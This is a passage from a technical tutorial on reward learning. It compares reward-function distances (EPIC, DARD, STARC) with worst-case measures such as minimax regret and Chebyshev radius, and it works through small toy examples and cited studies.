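The feasible share of the weight space also depends on the units of the features. Suppose a delivery robot's reward has a weight $w_1$ for each minute saved and $w_2$ for each metre of walking avoided, and feedback shows that $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge 0$. The feasible weights then fill a 45-degree slice of the unit disk, or 12.5% of it. If the programmer records time in hours instead, the weight on time is 60 times larger, the same constraint becomes $w_1/60 \ge w_2 \ge 0$, and the slice shrinks to less than one degree, about 0.3% of the disk. Treating the share as a probability doesn't help, since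 that assumes a uniform prior, which has its own biases.

Volume also stops being useful for the more informative kinds of feedback. If an MCE expert plays the three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the feasible rewards form a line segment, which has zero volume. The feasible sets of all other MCE experts also have zero volume, so volume cannot distinguish between them. Zero volume also doesn't mean that the learner knows enough. If a person picks $a_1$ over $a_2$ 60% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, the feasible rewards lie in the plane $r_1 - r_2 = 0.41$ and have zero volume, but the learner knows nothing about how $a_2$ compares with $a_3$.

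A norm diameter does distinguish a short segment from a long one, but length is a poor guide here to what the learner knows. The segment for the 50/30/20 expert has a max-norm diameter of 0.08. For an MCE expert who plays all three actions equally often, the feasible set is the segment from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, which has a diameter of 1. The learner knows just as much about the ranking of policies in both cases.

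Small distances can also be misleading. The rewards $(0.01, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01, 0)$ are only 0.01 apart in the max norm but have different optimal actions, whereas $(0.01, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ are 0.99 apart but rank every policy identically.

These faults matter in practice when a learner chooses its own questions. A popular rule for noisy answers is to ask the question guaranteed to remove the most volume. Each answer removes a share of each reward's weight equal to the probability, under that reward, that the person would have answered otherwise. If the learner asks the person to compare a trajectory with itself, each answer has probability one half under every reward. Either answer therefore halves every reward's weight, which counts as removing half the volume but teaches the learner nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that such a question is a global optimum of the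 rule. Adding an "about equal" option prevents this failure, but learners that chose questions by information gain still learned significantly faster in the paper's simulations.

### EPIC: a distance for any environment

A better distance would ignore differences that never change behaviour. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the first distance to do this without training a policy, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Researchers had mostly judged a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing its behaviour. That is slow, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead, because a learned reward can be right about the best option and wrong about the rest, as in task B.

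EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form without shaping. It works with rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn from distributions the user picks. If shaping subtracts a potential $\Phi(s)$ from every reward in state $s$, the average reward in that state, $\mathbb{E}[r(s,A,S')]$, falls by the same amount. The formula subtracts this average, so the potential cancels. The term with $s'$ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

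The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1, r_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so neither does EPIC. This makes EPIC a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different objects.

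The two-room animal shows that the EPIC distance depends on which transitions the coverage distribution includes. Suppose we compare the original reward with the shaped one, both written as tables over rooms and levers, and draw rooms and levers uniformly. On the four transitions that can occur, the two rewards have the same standard form: $-1/8$ for staying cold, $1/8$ for crossing to the warm room, $5/8$ for staying warm and $-5/8$ for leaving. If the coverage distribution contains only these transitions, the distance is 0. Four other combinations of room, lever and next room cannot occur under the current wiring, such as pulling "stay" in the cold room and ending up in the warm one. With all eight in the coverage distribution, the correlation falls to 0.62 and the distance rises to 0.44. The larger distance is a fair warning if somebody may swap the wires, but if the wiring is permanent,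 it reflects events that never happen.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for a changing world, and their guarantee holds for any transition probabilities. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal for $r_1$ and $r_2$. Then

$$J(\pi_1; r_1) - J(\pi_2; r_1) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|r_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1, r_2).$$

The constant $K$ is large if the two policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage of $n$ states and $k$ actions, $K$ is at most $n^2k$, so regret goes to 0 as the distance does, but the bound on regret is loose. In the two rooms, $K = 8$ and $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$, so the factor in front of $\|r_1\|_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is 256. An animal that starts in the cold room can lose at most 1 under the original reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is well below 0.01.

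Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can give a matching lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference and regret is zero whatever the rewards.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the EPIC bound compares regret with $\|r_1\|_2$, the size of the numbers in the reward, rather than with the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get. Suppose two reward functions both assign a million to some impossible transition and are exact opposites on every possible one. Their correlation is almost 1 and their EPIC distance almost 0, yet optimising one gives the worst possible result under the other. The bound still holds, but only because $\|r_1\|_2$ is about a million.

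### DARD: transitions that can happen

Impossible transitions also cause a practical problem when the reward is learned. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No such transition appears in the training data, so a neural network assigns it an arbitrary reward, and EPIC averages over many such rewards.

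Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), assumes a model of the environment and draws next states from it:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a possible successor of $s$, and $S''$ a possible successor of $s'$. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC. In two simulated domains, a navigation task with several agents and a task of controlling a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than EPIC did.

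DARD has this advantage, but Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on regret. The last term also still includes some impossible transitions, because it pairs a successor of $s$ with a successor of $s'$, and there may be no action that leads from the first to the second. Skalse and colleagues use this to build a counterexample in which three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every transition in the cycle but differ on transitions that never occur. Every policy has a return of zero under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

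### STARC, step by step

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) defines distance relative to one environment. It has three steps, each of which leaves the user some choice.

The opening step removes everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies in that environment except scale, which means both shaping and $S'$-redistribution. Any linear map that does exactly this will serve. A convenient one fixes a reference policy $\pi$, computes its value $V^\pi$ under the reward, and sets

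$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s).$$

Each entry is the gain from taking action $a$ once and then returning to the reference policy. For the two rooms, let the reference policy always pull "stay". Under the original reward, this policy's value is 0 in the cold room and 2 in the warm one. The entries, in the order of the earlier table, are $(0, 1, 0, -2)$. Crossing once from the cold room gains 1, and leaving the warm room once loses 2. The shaped reward gives the same entries, and the shaped and rescaled reward gives $(0, 1/3, 0, -2/3)$.

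The next step divides by a norm to remove scale. With the Euclidean norm, all three versions of the animal's reward become $(0, 0.45, 0, -0.89)$.

The final step measures the distance between the standardised rewards, for example as half the Euclidean distance, which lies between 0 and 1. The three versions are at distance 0 from each other, as they should be. Raising the reward for leaving the warm room from 0 to 0.3 also preserves the best policy but changes how much worse some other policies are. The changed reward standardises to $(0, 0.51, 0, -0.86)$, which is 0.034 from the original.

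In general, a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for every distance built by this recipe. They concern any pair of policies such that $r_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, so that someone who trusts $r_2$ would accept a move from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. Write $\Delta_1 = \max_\pi J(\pi; r_1) - \min_\pi J(\pi; r_1)$ for the range of returns under $r_1$. For every such pair,

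$$J(\pi_1; r_1) - J(\pi_2; r_1) \;\le\; U\,\Delta_1\, d(r_1, r_2),$$

and for at least one such pair,

$$J(\pi_1; r_1) - J(\pi_2; r_1) \;\ge\; L\,\Delta_1\, d(r_1, r_2).$$

The positive constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment and the chosen recipe but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for every move of this kind to be safe. Any other pseudometric with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so other distances of this type can offer little fundamental improvement.

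The upper bound follows from the linearity of returns. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standardised rewards, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the occupancy measures of the two policies. Standardising preserves differences in return up to scale, so the loss under $r_1$ is proportional to $\langle s_1, \eta_1 - \eta_2\rangle$. Since $r_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high, $\langle s_2, \eta_1 - \eta_2\rangle$ is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot make the total smaller:

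$$\langle s_1, \eta_1 - \eta_2\rangle \;\le\; \langle s_1 - s_2,\, \eta_1 - \eta_2\rangle \;\le\; \|s_1 - s_2\|_2\,\|\eta_1 - \eta_2\|_2.$$

Occupancy measures can only be so far apart, so a small gap between the standardised rewards leaves little to lose.

The lower bound can be understood geometrically by treating the two rewards as vectors in the space of occupancy measures. The moves that raise the return under $r_2$ but lower it under $r_1$ form a wedge as wide as the angle between the vectors, so such moves exist whenever the angle is positive. Every STARC distance equals this angle up to constant factors.

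### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, where they could compute the regret of optimal policies exactly. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the reference-policy map above. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised the STARC figure to 0.873, and one combination of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052.

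Estimates from samples are much rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task called Reacher, the same team compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the estimate was about 0.9, probably because the calculation adds up absolute errors, so the noise never averages out. The estimates were 1.7 for the negated reward and 1.4 for a random one, so the order was right but the sizes were wrong. A diameter calculated from such estimates would suggest that a learner knew little about the reward even if it had pinned the reward down completely.

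Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, raise two further difficulties. STARC's reference-policy map requires a value function, and computing one can take about as much work as training a policy, which the distances were supposed to avoid. EPIC and DARD take less computation but require dense samples of transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance adds further averages to the standard form so that it tolerates missing transitions. In tests on environments from grids to the strategy game StarCraft II, rewards from the same agent came out more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, than under EPIC and DARD.

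Researchers now routinely use EPIC as a score. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between reward models based on vision-language models and the true reward in every environment tested, and takes this as evidence that the rewards had improved. But a lower distance may not mean a better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined methods that rewrite a reward over several rounds and measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to a reference reward. The rank correlation between that distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 on a set of robot-manipulation tasks and +0.08 on simulated locomotion and control tasks in MuJoCo. The rewards also did not move closer to the reference over the rounds.

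These results are compatible with the theorems. A large EPIC distance never implied a large regret, and the upper bound applies to optimal policies, whereas a reward far from the reference may be easier to learn from. The study also sampled transitions from a competent policy, which may have contributed to the results. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage, which would include the mistakes of a policy that is still learning. Even so, the near-zero correlations are a reason not to treat a moderate distance as a forecast of performance.

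All these comparisons need a reference reward, which is usually available only in benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distances for datasets that include the true rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectory distributions matches a person's. Shaping cannot affect this ranking if all the distributions start from the same states. The diameter of a feasible set also needs no reference reward, because it compares two candidate rewards that the learner already has.

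### The diameter as an angle

In the three-action example, removing constants means subtracting the average of the three rewards, which projects the cube onto a plane. Removing scale then leaves only each reward's direction in that plane. A constant reward has no direction, so the angles below exclude it. The direction of $(1,0,0)$ lies midway between those of $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, at 60 degrees from each.

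The demonstration leaves every direction from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$ feasible, so the diameter is 120 degrees out of a possible 180. Learning the useless fact about the soup, that $r_1 \ge 0.9$, no longer counts as progress, because the rewards at both ends already have $r_1 = 1$ and the diameter stays at 120. Learning the useful comparison, that $a_2$ is at least as good as $a_3$, removes everything on one side of $(1,0,0)$ and reduces the diameter to 60 degrees.

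The angle can also measure sets that have no volume. The segment left by the 50/30/20 expert is a single direction, so its diameter is 0. Skalse and Abate prove that the diameter is 0 for every MCE or Boltzmann expert under any distance with both STARC bounds. For optimal experts the diameter depends on the observed behaviour, so they distinguish the upper diameter, which is the largest that any behaviour can leave, from the lower diameter, which is the smallest. With three actions, an expert who plays only $a_1$ leaves a diameter of 120 degrees, while one who plays $a_1$ and $a_2$ but never $a_3$ leaves only the direction $(1,1,0)$. The lower diameter is therefore 0 and the upper is 120 degrees, or 0.87 when measured as half the Euclidean distance.

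An angle can also show which comparisons between policies are safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to determine when a reward within a given angle of the learned one could reverse the order of two policies. If the learned reward $r$ has had its constants removed and gives policy $B$ a higher return than policy $A$, an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees allows a reversal exactly when

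$$J(\pi_B; r) - J(\pi_A; r) \;<\; \sin\theta \;\|r\|_2\,\|\eta^{B} - \eta^{A}\|_2.$$

With a learned reward of $(1, 0.6, 0.2)$, $a_2$ leads $a_3$ by 0.4 and the product of the two lengths is 0.8, so an error of up to 30 degrees cannot reverse their order.

However, the diameter gives only a weak guarantee about regret. In this example, the constant in the STARC upper bound is $U = 4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.31$ for half the Euclidean distance. The bound on the loss is twice the range of returns at 120 degrees and still 1.15 times the range at 60 degrees. No policy can lose more than the whole range, so neither bound rules anything out. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the range, the feasible rewards would have to lie within about 5 degrees of one another. Even a tighter bound could not rule out a total loss at 60 degrees. The rewards $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ are 60 degrees apart, and switching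 from $a_1$ to $a_2$ loses nothing under $(1,1,0)$ but loses the whole range under $(1,0,0)$.

A wide angle can also be harmless. In task A the learner needs to know nothing more, yet the diameter is still 120 degrees, because STARC distances take account of every pair of policies, including those that nobody would use. The rewards $(1, 0.9, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.9)$ are 110 degrees apart because they disagree about $a_2$ and $a_3$, but the learner in task A has no reason to play either action. For robots that choose their own questions, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) suggests learning the reward only up to an equivalence class that reflects the behaviour of interest. If two rewards count as equivalent whenever $a_1$ is a best action under both, the demonstration has already settled task A. But choosing the equivalence requires knowing the application.

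For task B, it helps to compute the distance in the environment where the learner will act, as Skalse and colleagues recommend. Because $a_1$ is gone there, removing constants leaves only $r_2 - r_3$, and removing scale leaves only its sign. The demonstration then leaves the diameter at its maximum of 180 degrees, as does the fact about the soup. The comparison reduces it to 0, setting aside exact ties.

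Even so, the angle does not measure how much reward the learner could lose. Suppose a person adds that neither $a_2$ nor $a_3$ is worth more than 0.01. The sign of $r_2 - r_3$ is as uncertain as before, so the diameter in task B is still 180 degrees, but the learner can now lose at most 0.01 by choosing the wrong action.

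## The worst-case loss that remains for a given use

To find out how much harm the remaining ambiguity could do, the learner has to measure the loss directly. Lazzati and Metelli proposed judging each candidate reward by the largest error it could cause over the feasible set in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025). The revised version, which appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, applies the same idea to anything a learner may have to choose, such as a policy, a number or a reward.

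In this framework an application is a pair $(\mathcal{X}, L)$. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the options, and $L(r,x) \ge 0$ is the loss from option $x$ if the target reward is $r$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the feasible set. Option $x$ could lose as much as $\max_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r,x)$. The robust choice is the option that makes this maximum smallest, and the maximum it achieves is the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application:

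$$I = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\; L(r,x).$$

Since the target reward lies in $\mathcal{F}$, the robust choice never loses more than $I$, and no other choice has a better guarantee. Correct new feedback can only shrink $\mathcal{F}$, so it never raises $I$.

| Application | Options | Loss if the target reward is $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an optimal expert | policies in the expert's environment | regret |
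| Planning in a new environment | policies in that environment | regret, with returns computed there |
| Comparing two policies | a number $x$, the estimated gap in return | $\lvert x - (J(\pi_1; r) - J(\pi_2; r))\rvert$ |
| Learning the reward itself | rewards $\hat r$ | a distance $d(\hat r, r)$, such as the max norm |

Copying an optimal expert has zero regret under every feasible reward, so $I = 0$ for imitation, even if the demonstrations reveal little about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that some imitation algorithms already solve a problem of this form. These algorithms minimize the policy's worst-case shortfall from the expert over a broad class of rewards, such as all rewards linear in known features.

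### The loss in the two tasks

In task A the learner can copy the expert, so $I = 0$. In task B, where $a_1$ is unavailable, let the learner play $a_2$ with probability $q$ and $a_3$ otherwise. Its regret is $(1-q)(r_2 - r_3)$ if $a_2$ is better and $q(r_3 - r_2)$ if $a_3$ is better. The demonstration allows a gap of up to 1 in either direction, as in $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, so the worst-case regret is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. The learner minimises this by choosing $q = 1/2$, so the uninformativeness is $1/2$. A learner that picks an arbitrary feasible reward and optimises it could lose 1, because it might pick $(1,1,0)$ when the target is $(1,0,1)$.

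We can also ask how much better $a_2$ is than $a_3$, which is a comparison of two policies. If the gap in return ranges from $m$ to $M$ over the feasible set, the robust estimate is the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, and its largest possible error is half the range, $(M-m)/2$. The table gives the uninformativeness for all three uses.

| What the learner knows | Task A | Task B | Estimating $r_2 - r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
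| The expert always plays $a_1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The same, but the expert may lose up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| An optimal expert plays $a_1$, and $r_1 \ge 0.9$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| An optimal expert plays $a_1$, and $r_2, r_3 \le 0.01$ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| An optimal expert plays $a_1$, and $r_2 \ge r_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| An MCE expert ($\alpha = 1$) plays 50/30/20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fact about the soup, $r_1 \ge 0.9$, changes nothing, although it removed most of the volume. Learning that neither alternative is worth more than 0.01 doesn't affect the angle in task B, but it reduces the possible loss a hundredfold. Comparing $a_2$ with $a_3$ settles task B but leaves an error of up to $1/2$ in the estimate. A learner that knows only that $a_2$ is better could not tell whether getting it instead of $a_3$ is worth giving up 0.3 in reward.

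The value of $1/2$ in task B is an average over the coin toss. After the toss, the learner loses either 0 or up to 1. If it faces the same choice every day, playing each action half the time limits its average loss to $1/2$. The guarantee is less reassuring for a single irreversible choice. If the learner is not allowed to randomise, its uninformativeness is 1.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the estimation problem with a simulated three-lane road. A fictional person, Alice, values passing a ball, a square and a triangle at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the learner has to estimate how much more reward she would get from always steering right than from always steering left. One demonstration and five comparisons, generated at random from Alice's reward, leave the gap anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so they do not determine which of the two policies she prefers. The robust estimate is 0.20 and its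 error is at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The true gap is 0.39, so the robust estimate is wrong by 0.19.

### Planning and minimax regret

When the options are policies and the loss is regret, the uninformativeness is a quantity that decision theorists already knew as minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to planning with imprecisely known rewards. They credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Written with occupancy measures, it is

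$$\min_{\eta}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\; \max_{\eta'}\; \langle \eta' - \eta,\, r\rangle.$$

One can read this as a game in which the learner picks a policy with occupancy measure $\eta$, and an adversary then picks the feasible reward and the rival policy $\eta'$ that make the learner's choice look worst. Regan and Boutilier considered rewards that a user has only partly specified, but their feasible set can also come from demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli treat this game as one case of a broader definition that covers estimates and learned rewards as well as policies.

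Most earlier work on planning with uncertain models used maximin, which maximises the lowest possible return, $\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi; r)$. Maximin fails even in task A, where the reward $(0,0,0)$ is feasible. Every policy then has a lowest return of 0, so the criterion gives no reason to play $a_1$ instead of $a_3$. Regret avoids this problem because it compares policies under one reward at a time, and every policy has zero regret under $(0,0,0)$.

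Maximin can also be too cautious. Suppose $a_2$ is worth 0.3 and $a_3$ is worth either 0.2 or 1. Maximin selects $a_2$, which gives up a possible gain of 0.7 to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.1. The minimax-regret policy chooses $a_3$ with probability 7/8, and its expected regret is at most 0.0875.

### When the output is a reward

Sometimes the learner has to output a reward $\hat r$, either because people want to know the reward itself or because its use is still undecided. For example, someone may later ask for the return of one trajectory. The learner can prepare for every such question by using the loss $\max_\tau |G(\tau; \hat r) - G(\tau; r)|$, where $G(\tau; r)$ is the return of $\tau$ under $r$.

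When the loss is a distance, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the centre of the smallest ball that covers the set. The uninformativeness is the radius of that ball, called the Chebyshev radius. If an arbitrary feasible reward is chosen instead, the worst-case loss is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two rewards in it.

The Chebyshev centre may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the learner knows only that the three rewards are between 0 and 1 and add up to at least 2. Each reward on its own can still be anything from 0 to 1, so under the max norm the centre is $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$, which is never more than $1/2$ from the target. But its entries add up to 1.5, so the learner knows that it is not the target reward. (This is a rescaled version of an example that Lazzati and Metelli use.)

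They also give a proof for rewards that the learner will use for planning. Let the loss be the planning loss,

$$d_{\text{plan}}(\hat r, r) = \max_\pi J(\pi; r) - \min_{\pi \text{ optimal for } \hat r} J(\pi; r),$$

which is the regret under $r$ of the worst policy that $\hat r$ makes optimal. With three actions and one step, let the feasible set contain only $(1, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1, 0.5)$. Planning with the first reward gives $a_1$, which loses 1 if the second is the target, and planning with the second can lose 1 in the same way. Any reward that makes $a_3$ the only best action loses just 0.5 in either case, and no reward does better. Neither feasible reward makes $a_3$ best, so the robust choice is outside the set. The conclusion still holds if every weighted average of the two rewards is feasible. In each of those averages, $a_3$ is worth 0.5 and the better of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is worth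 at least as much, so $a_3$ is never the only best action.

A robust learner may make a prediction that is certainly wrong, just as it may choose a reward that is certainly not the target. In an example by Lazzati and Metelli, a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Either the driver always drives fast, or the driver breaks the limit only when late. For a day with time to spare, the robust learner predicts 75 km/h, which matches neither explanation but is wrong by at most 25. This is sensible if the loss is the difference in speed. If every error above 10 km/h were equally bad, 75 would be a poor answer, since it would be off by more than 10 under either explanation.

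How much can the centre improve on an arbitrary feasible reward? For a true metric, it can at most halve the worst-case error. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two feasible rewards farthest apart, at distance $D$. By the triangle inequality, any choice $c$ satisfies $D \le d(r_1, c) + d(c, r_2)$, so $c$ is at least $D/2$ from one of them. For the Euclidean distance there is also a bound from above, which the mathematician Heinrich Jung proved in 1901. In $n$ dimensions,

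$$\frac{D}{2} \;\le\; \text{radius} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n+1)}}\; D.$$

The factor on the right is 0.61 for three rewards and approaches 0.71 as $n$ grows. An equilateral triangle reaches the upper limit for the plane, with a radius of 0.58 times its side. The Euclidean centre therefore reduces the worst-case error by at least 29% compared with an arbitrary member of the feasible set.

However, a centre that is robust for one loss can do badly under another. After the expert has played $a_1$, the Euclidean centre of the feasible set is $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$, halfway between the two most distant rewards, $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. As an estimate of the reward values, it exactly halves the worst-case error. But if the learner plans with it in task A, all three actions look equally good, and playing $a_3$ could lose 1 even though the demonstration had already identified an optimal action. Lazzati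 and Metelli therefore recommend computing a separate reward for each application.

The planning loss behaves differently because it is not a metric. It is not symmetric, since planning with $(1,0,0)$ loses nothing when the target is $(1,1,0)$, but a planner using $(1,1,0)$ when the target is $(1,0,0)$ may play $a_2$ and lose 1. The triangle inequality also fails. When the target is $(1,0,0)$, planning with $(0.5,0,0)$ loses nothing and planning with $(0,1,0)$ loses 1, yet planning with $(0,1,0)$ loses only 0.5 when the target is $(0.5,0,0)$.

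The radius can therefore be zero while the diameter is as large as possible, as in task A. The feasible set there contains the constant reward, under which $a_2$ is optimal. Choosing $a_2$ could lose 1, so the diameter is 1. The set also contains $(1,0,0)$, under which only $a_1$ is optimal. Choosing $a_1$ loses nothing under any feasible reward, so the radius is 0. This gives some support to Ng and Russell's rule of picking the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives, since any reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one is a robust choice for imitation. The rule does not help in task B, because $(1,0,0)$ does not distinguish $a_2$ from $a_3$.

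Task B also shows a disadvantage of outputting a reward rather than a policy. Any reward that makes a mixture of two actions optimal also makes each action optimal on its own, so no reward can force a planner to randomise between them. A learner that outputs a policy can randomise and limit its loss to $1/2$, but a learner that outputs a reward for someone else to optimise has an uninformativeness of 1.

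### How large a disagreement matters

The yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues gives the same answer for every positive $\Delta$ when the feasible rewards are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1-\Delta, 1, 0)$ and the learner wants an optimal policy. The uninformativeness distinguishes these cases. If the learner plays $a_1$ with probability $p$ and $a_2$ otherwise, it loses $1-p$ under the first reward and $p\Delta$ under the second. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal:

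$$1 - p = p\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}, \qquad I = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

For $\Delta = 0.01$, the robust policy plays $a_1$ about 99% of the time and loses at most 0.0099. For $\Delta = 1$, it plays $a_1$ half the time and loses at most $1/2$.

The 2025 revision of Lazzati and Metelli's preprint mistakenly recommends mixing $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally for small $\Delta$. An equal mix loses $1/2$ under the first reward however small $\Delta$ is, which is far worse than always playing $a_1$, and it is the robust choice only at $\Delta = 1$. The revision also gives the uninformativeness as $\Delta$, which is the value for a learner that may not randomise and so does best by always playing $a_1$. The slip does not affect the preprint's argument, because the uninformativeness goes to zero with $\Delta$ whether or not the learner may randomise.

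In practice, the learner can set a tolerance and check whether some option's loss stays within it under every feasible reward. With a tolerance of zero, this condition is slightly weaker than the yes-or-no test, because the sets of optimal policies need not be identical, though Lazzati and Metelli say it recovers that test.

### Finding the robust policy

How hard the calculation is depends on the application. To compare two policies, the learner needs only the largest and smallest gap in return over the feasible set. With the linear constraints derived earlier for optimal experts and hard preferences, these are two linear programs. (Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the same two numbers from data.)

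Minimax regret is much harder to compute. For a fixed policy, regret is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, and therefore convex. The maximum of a convex function over a polytope lies at a corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of reward entries. Working backwards one time step at a time, as in ordinary planning, does not help either because, as Regan and Boutilier point out, it would let the adversary pick a different reward at each step, although the person has only one.

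Their method builds up the adversary's options gradually:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a short list of rewards.
2. Find the feasible reward that gives this policy the largest regret.
3. If that regret is greater than the value from step 1, add the reward to the list and repeat. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

If the list in task B starts with $(1,1,0)$, step 1 selects $a_2$ with an apparent worst-case loss of 0, and step 2 finds $(1,0,1)$, under which $a_2$ loses 1. With both rewards on the list, step 1 selects the fair coin, with a worst-case loss of $1/2$. Step 2 finds no reward that gives a larger loss, so the method stops.

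Step 1 is a linear program. Step 2 is a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and it accounts for most of the computation. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the whole problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist.

The same paper gives a method for easier cases, based on the fact that the adversary's rival policy is always optimal for some feasible reward. Such policies are called nondominated. Given a list of them, step 2 becomes a series of small linear programs, one per policy. On random problems with five actions and up to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version, not counting the time to compile the list.

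The length of the list depends mainly on how many independent numbers describe the reward. With two such numbers, going from 4 to 64 states increased the average list from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states and more complex rewards, it grew much faster:

| Numbers describing the reward | Nondominated policies (average) | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
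| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The times are for 2010 hardware, but their growth is the greater obstacle, since a reward with a separate entry for each of 64 states would need 64 numbers. Regan and Boutilier report that using a small part of the list often gives nearly the right answer, and they had earlier found that relaxing the yes-or-no variables in step 2 also works well. Both approximations give the adversary fewer or weaker options, so they can underestimate the uninformativeness. A guarantee requires solving step 2 exactly at least once, for the policy the learner will use.

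### The effect of reward bounds

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* points out that the worst-case loss in a new environment can be infinite for every policy unless the learner restricts the rewards to a bounded region. This is because multiplying a feasible reward by a thousand leaves an optimal expert's behaviour unchanged but makes every policy's regret a thousand times larger. The paper also notes that it is unclear what bias the choice of region introduces.

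In task B, raising the maximum reward from 1 to 100 raises the uninformativeness from $1/2$ to 50, but the robust choice is still a fair coin. If the three rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the uninformativeness is $1/4$. Unequal limits also change the policy. If $a_3$ can be worth at most 0.5 and the other limits stay the same, the robust learner plays $a_2$ two thirds of the time and loses at most $1/3$. The expert's behaviour is identical in all of these cases. Of the values in the earlier table, only the zeros hold for any bounds.

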